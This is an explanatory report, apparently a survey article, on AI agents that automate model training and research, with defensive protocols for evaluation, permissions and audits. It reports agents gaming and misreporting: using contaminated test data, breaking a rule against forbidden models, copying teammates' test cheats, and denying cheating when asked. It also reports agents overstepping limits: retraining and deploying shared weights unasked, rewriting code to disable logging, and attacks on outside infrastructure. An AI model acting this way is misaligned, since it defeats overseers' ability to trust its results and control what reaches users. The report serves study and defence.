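- Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's own instruction-tuned model after its attempts at training had failed.

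Some of these are less clearly cheating than others. Engineers routinely study a model's failures, but they should do it on development questions and keep the test separate. An agent can also use a contaminated dataset by accident. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, often trained on function-calling data from a subset that was labelled "train" but contained the test.

In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. About seven hours in, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

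They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The audit is weak evidence for this, because the most-flagged and least-flagged agents scored within two points of each other.

The judge, which ran on GPT-5.1 Codex, gave verdicts only on contamination and forbidden models, so it could miss other violations, such as misuse of an access key. Its instructions for doubtful cases are inconsistent. They class data of uncertain origin as forbidden, but they also call for a verdict of "no contamination" whenever the arguments against contamination are stronger. Rank and colleagues accept that the judge may miss violations and may report ones that did not occur. Several agents described what they were doing in code comments, and an agent that left no comments would be harder to catch.

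New questions of the same kind provide a more direct test, and Athanor used its sealed tests this way. The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the developer also needs scores from a model that trained on neither set. If that model drops from 58% on the old questions to 55% on the new ones, and the agent's model drops from 60% to 45%, the extra 12-point drop suggests that the agent's model had memorised some of the old answers.

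Protecting the evaluator better also prevents some cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented at ICML 2026, tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as tampering with the functions that check the work. Simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their results can also copy each other's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

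Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated.

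The effect of a warning depended on its timing. After an honest agent had warned the team, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

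Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a short programming problem with a faulty test. But a research team's shared record is similar enough to that setup to cause concern. Such a record helped the Parameter Golf specialists learn from each other's trials, and it would spread a recipe that exploited the evaluator just as efficiently.

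### From small models to large ones

Agents can run hundreds of experiments only if each one is small and short, so developers need to know whether the winning recipe also works on the model they want to improve. The researcher Jayden Teoh has argued that recipes found this way are overfitted, meaning that their advantage depends on the model size, text or training time used in the search. Repeating the runs with different random seeds can't detect this problem, because the gain may be real under those conditions.

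Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run is the best-known evidence against this criticism, because the agent's changes also worked on a model twice as deep. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the gains added up instead of cancelling out.

Batch size provides evidence for this criticism. The autoresearch agent improved its results in five-minute runs by halving the batch size from about 0.5 million tokens. A month earlier, nanochat, the larger program from which autoresearch came, had improved by doubling its batch size to 1 million tokens, in a run that took 5.2% less time than the previous one. According to nanochat's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, 0.5 million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model works better with larger batches.

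*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports similar reversals in image models. One agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, first on small datasets and then on ImageNet, a much larger one. Some settings that had improved the small model made the larger one worse, and the agent didn't recheck its earlier decisions unless someone prompted it. This was a single run on an unusual architecture, but any agent that works from its current best recipe could carry old settings forward in the same way.

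Data mixtures seem to transfer better, though not perfectly. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) took several recipes found with a 1.5-billion-weight model and tried them on one with 7 billion. The top two recipes swapped places, and the third fell to fifth.

Some improvements found on small models are more likely than others to carry over to large ones. Batch sizes and learning rates often need retuning at a new scale. A bug fix, such as adding the attention multiplier that Karpathy's agent found was missing, is more likely to help at any size. Muon, an optimiser from a speedrun on a small model, can also work in large models, but Prime Intellect doubts that most speedrun methods would.

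A scale check compares the old and new recipes at several model sizes and training lengths. Suppose the new recipe leads by 0.010 bits per byte after five minutes, 0.004 after an hour and 0.001 after ten hours. It probably just speeds up early learning, so the developer should expect little or no improvement from it in a run of several weeks.

### Does the cheap measure track the real goal?

A recipe can keep its lead at every size without producing a better model if the score measures the wrong thing. SWE-PreTrain, from December 2026, is a useful test of this because Chai used bits per byte on coding agents' commands and edits to search for the recipe, but judged the finished models on 91 real software problems.

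In earlier work, Chai measured how well models predicted complete recordings of agents at work. Models that predicted the recordings better tended to do worse on a test of command-line tasks, because the recordings included terminal output, which an agent reads but does not write. Scores based only on the commands that agents wrote tended to be better for models that did better on the test.

The recipe from the search beat a standard one at all four sizes that Chai tried. Three of the comparisons were:

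| Approximate size, excluding the vocabulary table | Standard recipe, problems solved | Recipe from the search, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million weights | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| 340 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 |
| 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 |

Each difference on its own could be due to chance. At the largest size, for example, the lead is nine problems, with a standard error of about six. But the lead is in the same direction at every size, which is more convincing and suggests that this measure tracks the goal.

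The test was fairly easy, since Chai chose problems that at least three earlier small models had solved. Each model had only one attempt at each problem. The winning recipe also included an architecture from Thinking Machines, so the results don't isolate what the automated search contributed. Finding out how often the measure would pick the wrong recipe would take a dozen or more recipes, each with both scores, and this comparison had only two.

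### What the model lost

A model can improve overall and still fail at tasks it used to do correctly. *Phantom Gains* (2026) counts both the gains and the losses after a model trains on its own answers. In one method, the model trains on whichever answer most of its attempts agree on. The table shows the results for three training seeds on the same 175 problems.

| Seed | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change |
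|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11 | +9 |
| 1 | 19 | 29 | −10 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | −6 |

The model learned about the same number of problems each time. Whether it improved depended on how many it lost.

The calendar company from earlier can make the same count. Suppose fine-tuning raises its score from 310 to 340 out of 500, with 80 requests newly right and 50 newly wrong. If the two models were equally good, gains and losses would split like coin tosses, so the company can calculate

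z = (gained − lost) ÷ √(gained + lost) = 30 ÷ √130 ≈ 2.6

A value this high would be unlikely by chance, so the new model is better on this kind of request. But 50 requests that used to work now fail. If 35 of those are requests to cancel an appointment, the company has a new fault to fix before anyone uses the model.

A model can also be worse at tasks the target test doesn't measure. Among the data recipes tested at 7 billion weights, one produced a model that scored 25.0% on GPQA and 72.0% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, while another produced a model that scored 19.6% and 76.2%. An agent that saw only the GPQA scores would choose the first recipe without detecting that its model scored 4.2 points lower on GSM8K.

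If a developer runs 40 tests and treats any drop significant at the 5% level as a warning, about two will give a false alarm even when nothing has changed. Repeating the flagged tests on new questions will rule out most false alarms. With only 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of nearly three points, so a test that small could easily miss a real loss of that size.

### A test protocol

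These checks work best in a fixed order, with the pass marks written down before the agent starts.

1. Seal the evaluator. Keep the final test's code and questions on a machine that the agent can't reach, and give the agent separate development questions. Remove anything that overlaps with either set from the training data. Use the sealed test once, on the final candidate. If the candidate fails and the agent tries again, write new questions, because the old ones have now influenced the search.

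2. Give both recipes an equal computing budget. The old and new recipes should get the same hardware and training time. They should also get the same amount of tuning. If the agent had 200 trials, let a conventional search spend 200 trials on the old recipe's settings. Otherwise the comparison may only show that nobody had tuned the old recipe.

3. Repeat the comparison with fresh seeds. First run the old recipe several times to estimate σ, then decide on δ, the smallest gain worth having. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each recipe needs about 12 × (σ ÷ δ)² runs. With a σ of 0.0015 and a δ of 0.002, that is seven runs each. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that automates much of this step. It measures the noise before it credits any improvement, then reruns the leading candidates on new seeds.

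4. Check the recipe at a larger scale. Train both recipes at two or more larger sizes, for longer, and on text from another source. Retune the learning rate and batch size each time. A developer who searched at full size can skip the larger models but should still try other data.

5. Run wide regression tests on the exact model that will go into use. Compare it with the model it will replace on every skill that users rely on, including ones the agent never worked on, and on speed, answer length and refusals of harmful requests. Count newly failed questions as well as averages. Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable on each test, and keep the old model if the new one exceeds any of those limits.

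## What unintended changes can an agent make, and how can developers limit them?

An agent that retrains a model to fix one fault can also change other parts of the model's behaviour. If the agent can also deploy models, it can put the changed model into use before anyone notices. The AI security company Irregular produced both problems in a September 2026 experiment that began with an ordinary request to fix a bug.

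### From a bug report to a new model

Irregular ran two copies of one open-weights model. One copy powered a coding agent, the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain, and both loaded from the same file of weights. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that the researchers had made up. For example, if a user asked for a new column showing each rating reduced by 1.09, the correct output was

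`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

At first, the application answered none of the held-out queries correctly. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some local tests, training tools, the weights and the deployment path.

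The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the fine-tuned version. The application and every later copy of the agent then ran on the new weights.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. Irregular describes completing the full update as "less reliable" than proposing it, but gives no success rate in its summary.

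Retraining was a reasonable fix, because the model didn't know the kelp language and the main alternative was to describe it in the prompt. The agent chose a standard engineering method for a goal that its instructions had left open, so its behavior in the experiment can be explained without a hidden motive.

### Leaked secrets and lost refusals

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. In one case, the updated model absorbed sensitive information during training and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In the other, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

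Ordinary training is enough to cause the leak. It teaches the model to predict the tokens in its training examples, including any passwords they contain. Suppose the calendar company's agent builds its examples from real requests. The model might then learn that a particular user has an appointment at a cancer clinic. The company's database may let only that user see the entry, but the weights have no such restriction, so another user might get the information by asking the right question.

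Refusals can disappear without any harmful example in the training data. Let L be the loss on the task, and let R be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model refuses a certain dangerous request. One small step of gradient descent on L changes R by approximately

change in R ≈ −learning rate × (gradient of L · gradient of R)

Let L be the loss on the task data, and let R be the negative log probability that the model refuses a dangerous request. If the gradients of L and R point partly in opposite directions, a small training step that lowers L raises R. Training on L alone does not correct this, because the task data contain no dangerous requests. If R rose by 0.005 at each step, it would be 0.5 higher after 100 steps, and the probability of a refusal would be e^−0.5, or about 61%, of its original value. A developer can mix examples of refusals into the training data, which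 adds R to the training loss. This mainly protects the kinds of refusal that the examples cover.

### From the laboratory to real systems

The experiment shows that an agent can take this route without being told to, and which conditions encourage it, but not how often agents do this in real companies.

The setup was permissive because one agent could access the weights, the training tools and the deployment path. A company that uses a model through another company's service doesn't face quite the same risk, because its agents can't access the weights. The task also favoured retraining. A score of 0% on an invented language strongly suggests that the model lacks some knowledge. The calendar assistant, by contrast, gets 62% of requests right, and changing the prompt could fix many of its errors.

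However, organisations that host their own models have good reason to use one capable model for several jobs, and their systems contain real secrets. Irregular considers its setup most relevant to these organisations. The two side effects were demonstrations, so they show that such changes can happen but not that a typical update causes them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* studies agents that improve themselves through experience, and finds that they can change in unintended and sometimes harmful ways through their model, memory, tools and workflow. This happened even in agents that ran on leading models. A developer who locks the weights still has to monitor the agent's memory, tools and workflow.

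### Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

A model can also start to behave badly on subjects unrelated to its new training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The broad effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class. The insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect by itself, and the intentions that the examples implied seem to have mattered.

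A research agent could supply similar data by accident, for instance by training a model on recordings of coding agents without removing those in which the agent cheated on its tests.

A very small change to the network can be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that earlier researchers produced the effect in several model families and sizes, and even with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA addition. For one matrix W, such an adapter is the product of two lists of numbers, b and a:

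W′ = W + baᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is only 8,192 trained numbers. An input x now produces an output that differs from the old one by

b × (a · x)

The output shifts along the same line, b, for every affected input, and only the size and sign of the shift vary. If a · x is 2.0 for a typical coding request and 1.2 for a request for personal advice, the output for the advice request shifts 60% as far as the output for the coding request, which the training was meant to change.

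Larger updates seem to behave in a partly similar way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity. The shifts on unrelated test questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the training prompts. The model's activity on a question before fine-tuning also helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so developers might be able to guess where to test first.

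A shared direction shows how a change could spread, but it doesn't explain why training finds a direction that affects the model's behavior in general when a narrower one would also fit the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes this question as open.

### How often does it happen?

The 2026 studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and they came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation in severity. These results would put the calendar company's 4-billion-weight model at low risk. But the earlier work with tiny adapters found the effect in models of many sizes, so a developer shouldn't treat small size as protection.

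Models in the same study usually learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. For services that don't release intermediate versions of a model, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. With that reduction, a model that gave bad answers 20% of the time would still give them about 4.7% of the time, which is far too often for a public product.

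Keeping 90% of performance can also mean losing most of the improvement from training. Suppose full training raises the calendar assistant from 310 correct requests to 360. Ninety per cent of 360 is 324, so the assistant would lose 36 of the 50 correct requests it had gained. An agent that is given only the task score would choose the fully trained version every time, so it also needs a measure of misalignment, taken at several points during training.

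Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the result on early stopping, because stopping early leaves the training loss higher. The finding suggests that a developer may have to accept a worse fit to the training data to avoid the side effect.

Restoring a misaligned model's earlier weights is safer than trying to repair it with further training, which may be harder than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the damage and the repair depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly restored good behaviour, but most of that rapid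 recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in answer length.

### Separate permissions to train, approve and deploy

The most direct protection is to make sure that no single account can both change a model and release it. The calendar company could divide the work like this:

| Account | Edit training code and train | Write to the final test | Approve a model | Change the live model |
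|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Yes, within a budget | No | No | No |
| Test program | No | No | No | No |
| Human reviewer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Release program | No | No | No | Yes, but only to an approved file |

The release program has to check that it is loading the file the reviewer approved. Otherwise, an agent with write access to the folder could replace the file after approval. The program can check the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, which changes if even one weight changes. A fifth account owns the final test, and a person uses that account to update the questions.

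Irregular also recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model for a given task. For example, developers who ask an agent to fix wrong answers could let it change only the application's code. They should enforce this limit by withholding the permissions needed to modify the model, because agents don't always follow written rules. One PostTrainBench agent broke a restriction that it had noted several hours earlier.

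Approval adds little time, relative to the search, when a long search ends in one model. Athanor's agents worked for 104 hours, so a full day of review would have lengthened the project by less than a quarter. Approving every decision is impractical for an agent like OPAL, which makes 50 to 200 decisions during a run. At ten minutes each, approvals would take 8 to 33 hours, and by then many of the decisions would be out of date. A developer can instead approve limits in advance, such as the files the agent may edit and the highest learning rate it may use, and review the finished model.

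The agent's own software needs similar protection. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of risks, gives the example of an agent that rewrites its code to turn off logging. It recommends write protection, version histories, integrity checks, and auditing and approving every change. A system such as AIDE² is meant to rewrite an agent's software, so its developer can't block all changes, but can run the logging and grading code under an account that the agent can't use.

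### An evaluator the agent cannot write to

In experiments, models have weakened research work without reviewers noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own machines. METR (2026) independently investigated OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that month, but did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Less dramatic cheating is common enough to plan for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action that serves the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If research tasks had the same rates and each run were independent, 20 runs would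 include at least one attempt with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.126)²⁰ ≈ 93%

for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 80% for Mythos Preview. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for protecting the evaluator. When the institute questioned models about their cheating, they often failed to admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

The test program should run on a machine where the agent can submit a model and receive a score but can't change anything. Some file formats for weights can contain executable code, so the program should accept only formats that hold just numbers. If the agent has designed a new network, the program has to run the agent's code to test it. It can run that code in an isolated process that gets the questions but not the answers, and grade the output in a separate process.

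This protection requires a second machine and some engineering work, slows feedback, and gives the agent less information. The Parameter Golf specialists made good use of precise error messages, so a developer should still return those that don't reveal test questions, such as how far a file is over the size limit.

### Tracing every checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. To find out where a fault came from, a developer needs a record for each checkpoint:

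record = (hash of the weights, parent checkpoints, code version, data version, settings, seed, test results)

The developer has to keep the weights as well as the code and data, at least for every model that anyone used or built on. Training again with the same recipe won't produce exactly the same file, because of processor noise.

Recording each model's parent checkpoints matters most when agents merge models, as Athanor's agents did. If one of the merged models had absorbed a password, its descendants might have carried traces of it. Someone with a complete record could list every affected model in seconds. The record should also note which checkpoints wrote training examples for later ones, because a fault can spread through data even when no weights are copied. Delay makes faults harder to deal with because the developer may have to withdraw each new model built on a bad one.

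Storage is the main cost. The calendar model takes 8 gigabytes, so 200 checkpoints take 1.6 terabytes. To resume training exactly, the developer must also save Adam's running averages, which add two numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, they bring each checkpoint to about 40 gigabytes and the total to 8 terabytes. LoRA additions are far smaller. A developer could keep all the records but delete the weights of failed experiments after a month.

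### Limits on computing, secrets and network access

A cap on processor-hours limits how much money a faulty agent can waste and how large a model it can train. It won't prevent a small retraining job like the one in the kelp experiment, because a cap low enough to do that would leave the agent too little computing to do much research.

Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, lists precautions for unattended coding agents: running them in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing network traffic, monitoring them, and denying them access to home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also discusses a case in which the environment around the model led to an exploit even though the model never followed a malicious instruction. A filter that looks only for malicious instructions would miss such a case.

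Keeping secrets away from the agent also keeps them out of the training data. The developer can give the agent temporary keys that work for a single job, and remove names, passwords and private messages from any logs it may train on. If a password gets into the weights anyway, replacing it works better than trying to train the model to forget it.

Cutting off the internet has a bigger drawback, because agents lose access to other people's work. Claude's best recipe in the spring speedrun, for example, used a method it found among other people's public submissions. A local copy of approved papers, software and datasets provides much of the same benefit, though someone has to maintain it. Athanor's agents built a competitive model from such a fixed collection.

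Network limits can also fail through simple mistakes. Dan Lahav, who runs the company behind the kelp experiment, said in November that a setup error had given models internet access during its security tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the isolation controls had not been configured for those tests and that the company fixed the error the same day. To catch such errors, a developer can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run and start the agent only if the attempt fails.

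Security measures alone may not be enough for the most capable agents. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls would not by themselves prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also need agents that stay within their task when a limit fails.

### Retesting behaviour before use

Capability tests can miss lost refusals, leaked secrets and emergent misalignment, so the final regression tests need a separate check for each. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a useful design that measures how much eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change between the base model and the fine-tuned one. It also reports capability, coherence and refusals, because a confused model can look misaligned. Each harmful training set has a matched harmless one, which helps separate the effect of the data from the effect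 of fine-tuning itself.

The calendar company could use the same comparison. Suppose the original model gives bad answers to 1% of the test prompts, a model trained on carefully checked calendar examples gives 3%, and the agent's model gives 9%. Then about 2 percentage points of the increase come from fine-tuning for this task and the other 6 from something specific to the agent's data or method.

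Rare failures take many prompts to rule out. If a model gives no bad answers to n independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad answers is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts. Testing eight behaviours this way needs about 2,400 prompts, or 4,800 answers if the developer also tests the old model. With a small model, the computing costs a few dollars, but people or a stronger model must grade the answers. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test.

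A developer can test for memorised secrets by planting harmless ones. Before training, the developer puts a random six-digit code in a private file that should never reach the training data. Afterwards, the developer prompts the model with the start of the sentence that contained the code, and ranks all one million possible codes by the probability the model gives them. If the model was not trained on the file, the right code has a one in 100,000 chance of ranking in the top ten. A high rank is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but a low rank is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may have memorised other text or may produce the code only in response to a different prompt.

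These checks take hours or days, so running all of them on every experiment would be wasteful. But developers need to run the full set on any model before it goes into use, even if the only change was a small repair.

### When agents write most of the code

Human approval is useful only if the reviewer understands what the agent changed. Walsh (2026) reports in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI wrote 80% of Claude's codebase. A single researcher at Mirendil left more than 99% of the coding and troubleshooting to agents. When agents do this much of the work, nobody can read all of it closely.

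The amount of reading depends on when the review takes place. Karpathy's two-day run made about 700 experiments. At ten minutes each, a person would need 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to review them all. Reviewing only the 20 or so changes that lowered the loss would take a little over three hours. That is manageable, but the rejected experiments still need automatic checks, because an agent can misuse a key or look for test answers in an experiment it later discards.

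Some changes, such as doubleAI's code layers and GPT-6 Astra's weight edit, are hard to review even with plenty of time. Developers can ask agents to make small changes, each with a stated purpose and a test. This will slow the search for improvements and may rule out a few that nobody can explain.

Other models can do much of the reading. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but the experiments only used short programs with a known fault. A second reviewer adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of bad changes would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 10% if the second missed half of what the first missed. A reviewer built on a different company's model is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, though it may still share some.

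People can then concentrate on the riskiest changes, such as any edit to the code for data, scoring or permissions, and on a random sample of the rest. If 2% of an agent's changes are bad, a careful review of 150 random ones has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent repeatedly makes bad changes, but a poor way to catch a single harmful edit, because a sample of 150 from 1,000 changes would miss it 85% of the time.

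## How much does this speed up AI development, and what have developers committed to do about it?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused most of the increase. Changes to training code are one part of this, along with data, experiments, reinforcement learning and ordinary engineering, but no published estimate gives their share.

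### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

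*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most Anthropic staff. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before either is released publicly. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. An index like this treats a benchmark much as an examiner treats a question, with a difficulty of its own:

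expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all of these together, so we can compare two models on the same scale even if they haven't taken all the same benchmarks.

The formula also shows why the index becomes unreliable when models do very well. Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is 10 points more capable scores 73%. But going from 30 to 40 points above the difficulty raises the score only from 95% to 98%, which is six more correct answers on a test of 200 questions. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a few questions can move a model's index by several points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch AI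 has changed its own method to estimate this uncertainty better.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

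METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate, though METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer.

### How much of the increase comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

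An 80% share of a doubling is smaller than it sounds. If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, the other factors account for 20% of the increase:

pace without the extra help from AI = 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

speed-up from AI = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

By this calculation, Anthropic works about 1.7 times as fast as it would without the extra AI help. The speedup from all AI assistance would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

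Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 has a plausible explanation that needs much less help from AI. The company may simply have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. In a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic had a single speed-up of similar size, in late 2025.

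That account fits the published data well, including METR's lower figure for all developers. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI now causes most of the increase, but that view depends partly on interviews and data that outsiders cannot see. dprkay suggests a mixture, with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend about 1.63 times as steep as before.

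### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists the removed material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they describe how much better training gets for a given amount of computing, which is what a research agent with access to the training code tries to improve. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

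Anthropic said it redacted the details because publishing them could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both points are reasonable, and the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

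### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure themselves

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

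The success rate also depends on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

These differences greatly affect how much time an agent saves. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task themselves if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 46%, the researcher spends an average of 1.95 hours and saves 35% of the time. The saving is 68% at a success rate of 79%, and 14% at a success rate of 25%. The real saving is probably larger, because a failed attempt often produces something the researcher can use.

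OpenAI's measures of use have grown faster than its success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. The November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, puts the median at $2,400 a day. Both figures use list prices.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents also ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so Fortune (2026) overstated it by describing it as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds running time but no useful output.

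The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. People still made most of the important choices. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed a person to intervene at least once.

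Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how they allocate their computing power, and how well people oversee the agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the result could change if they rated leadership differently.

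The figures for code are larger and less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Infobae (2026) later reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

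In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model multiplied their own working speed by about 12 on average, Brinsa reports. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person can write an analysis script 12 times faster and still wait just as long for the training run it will analyse.

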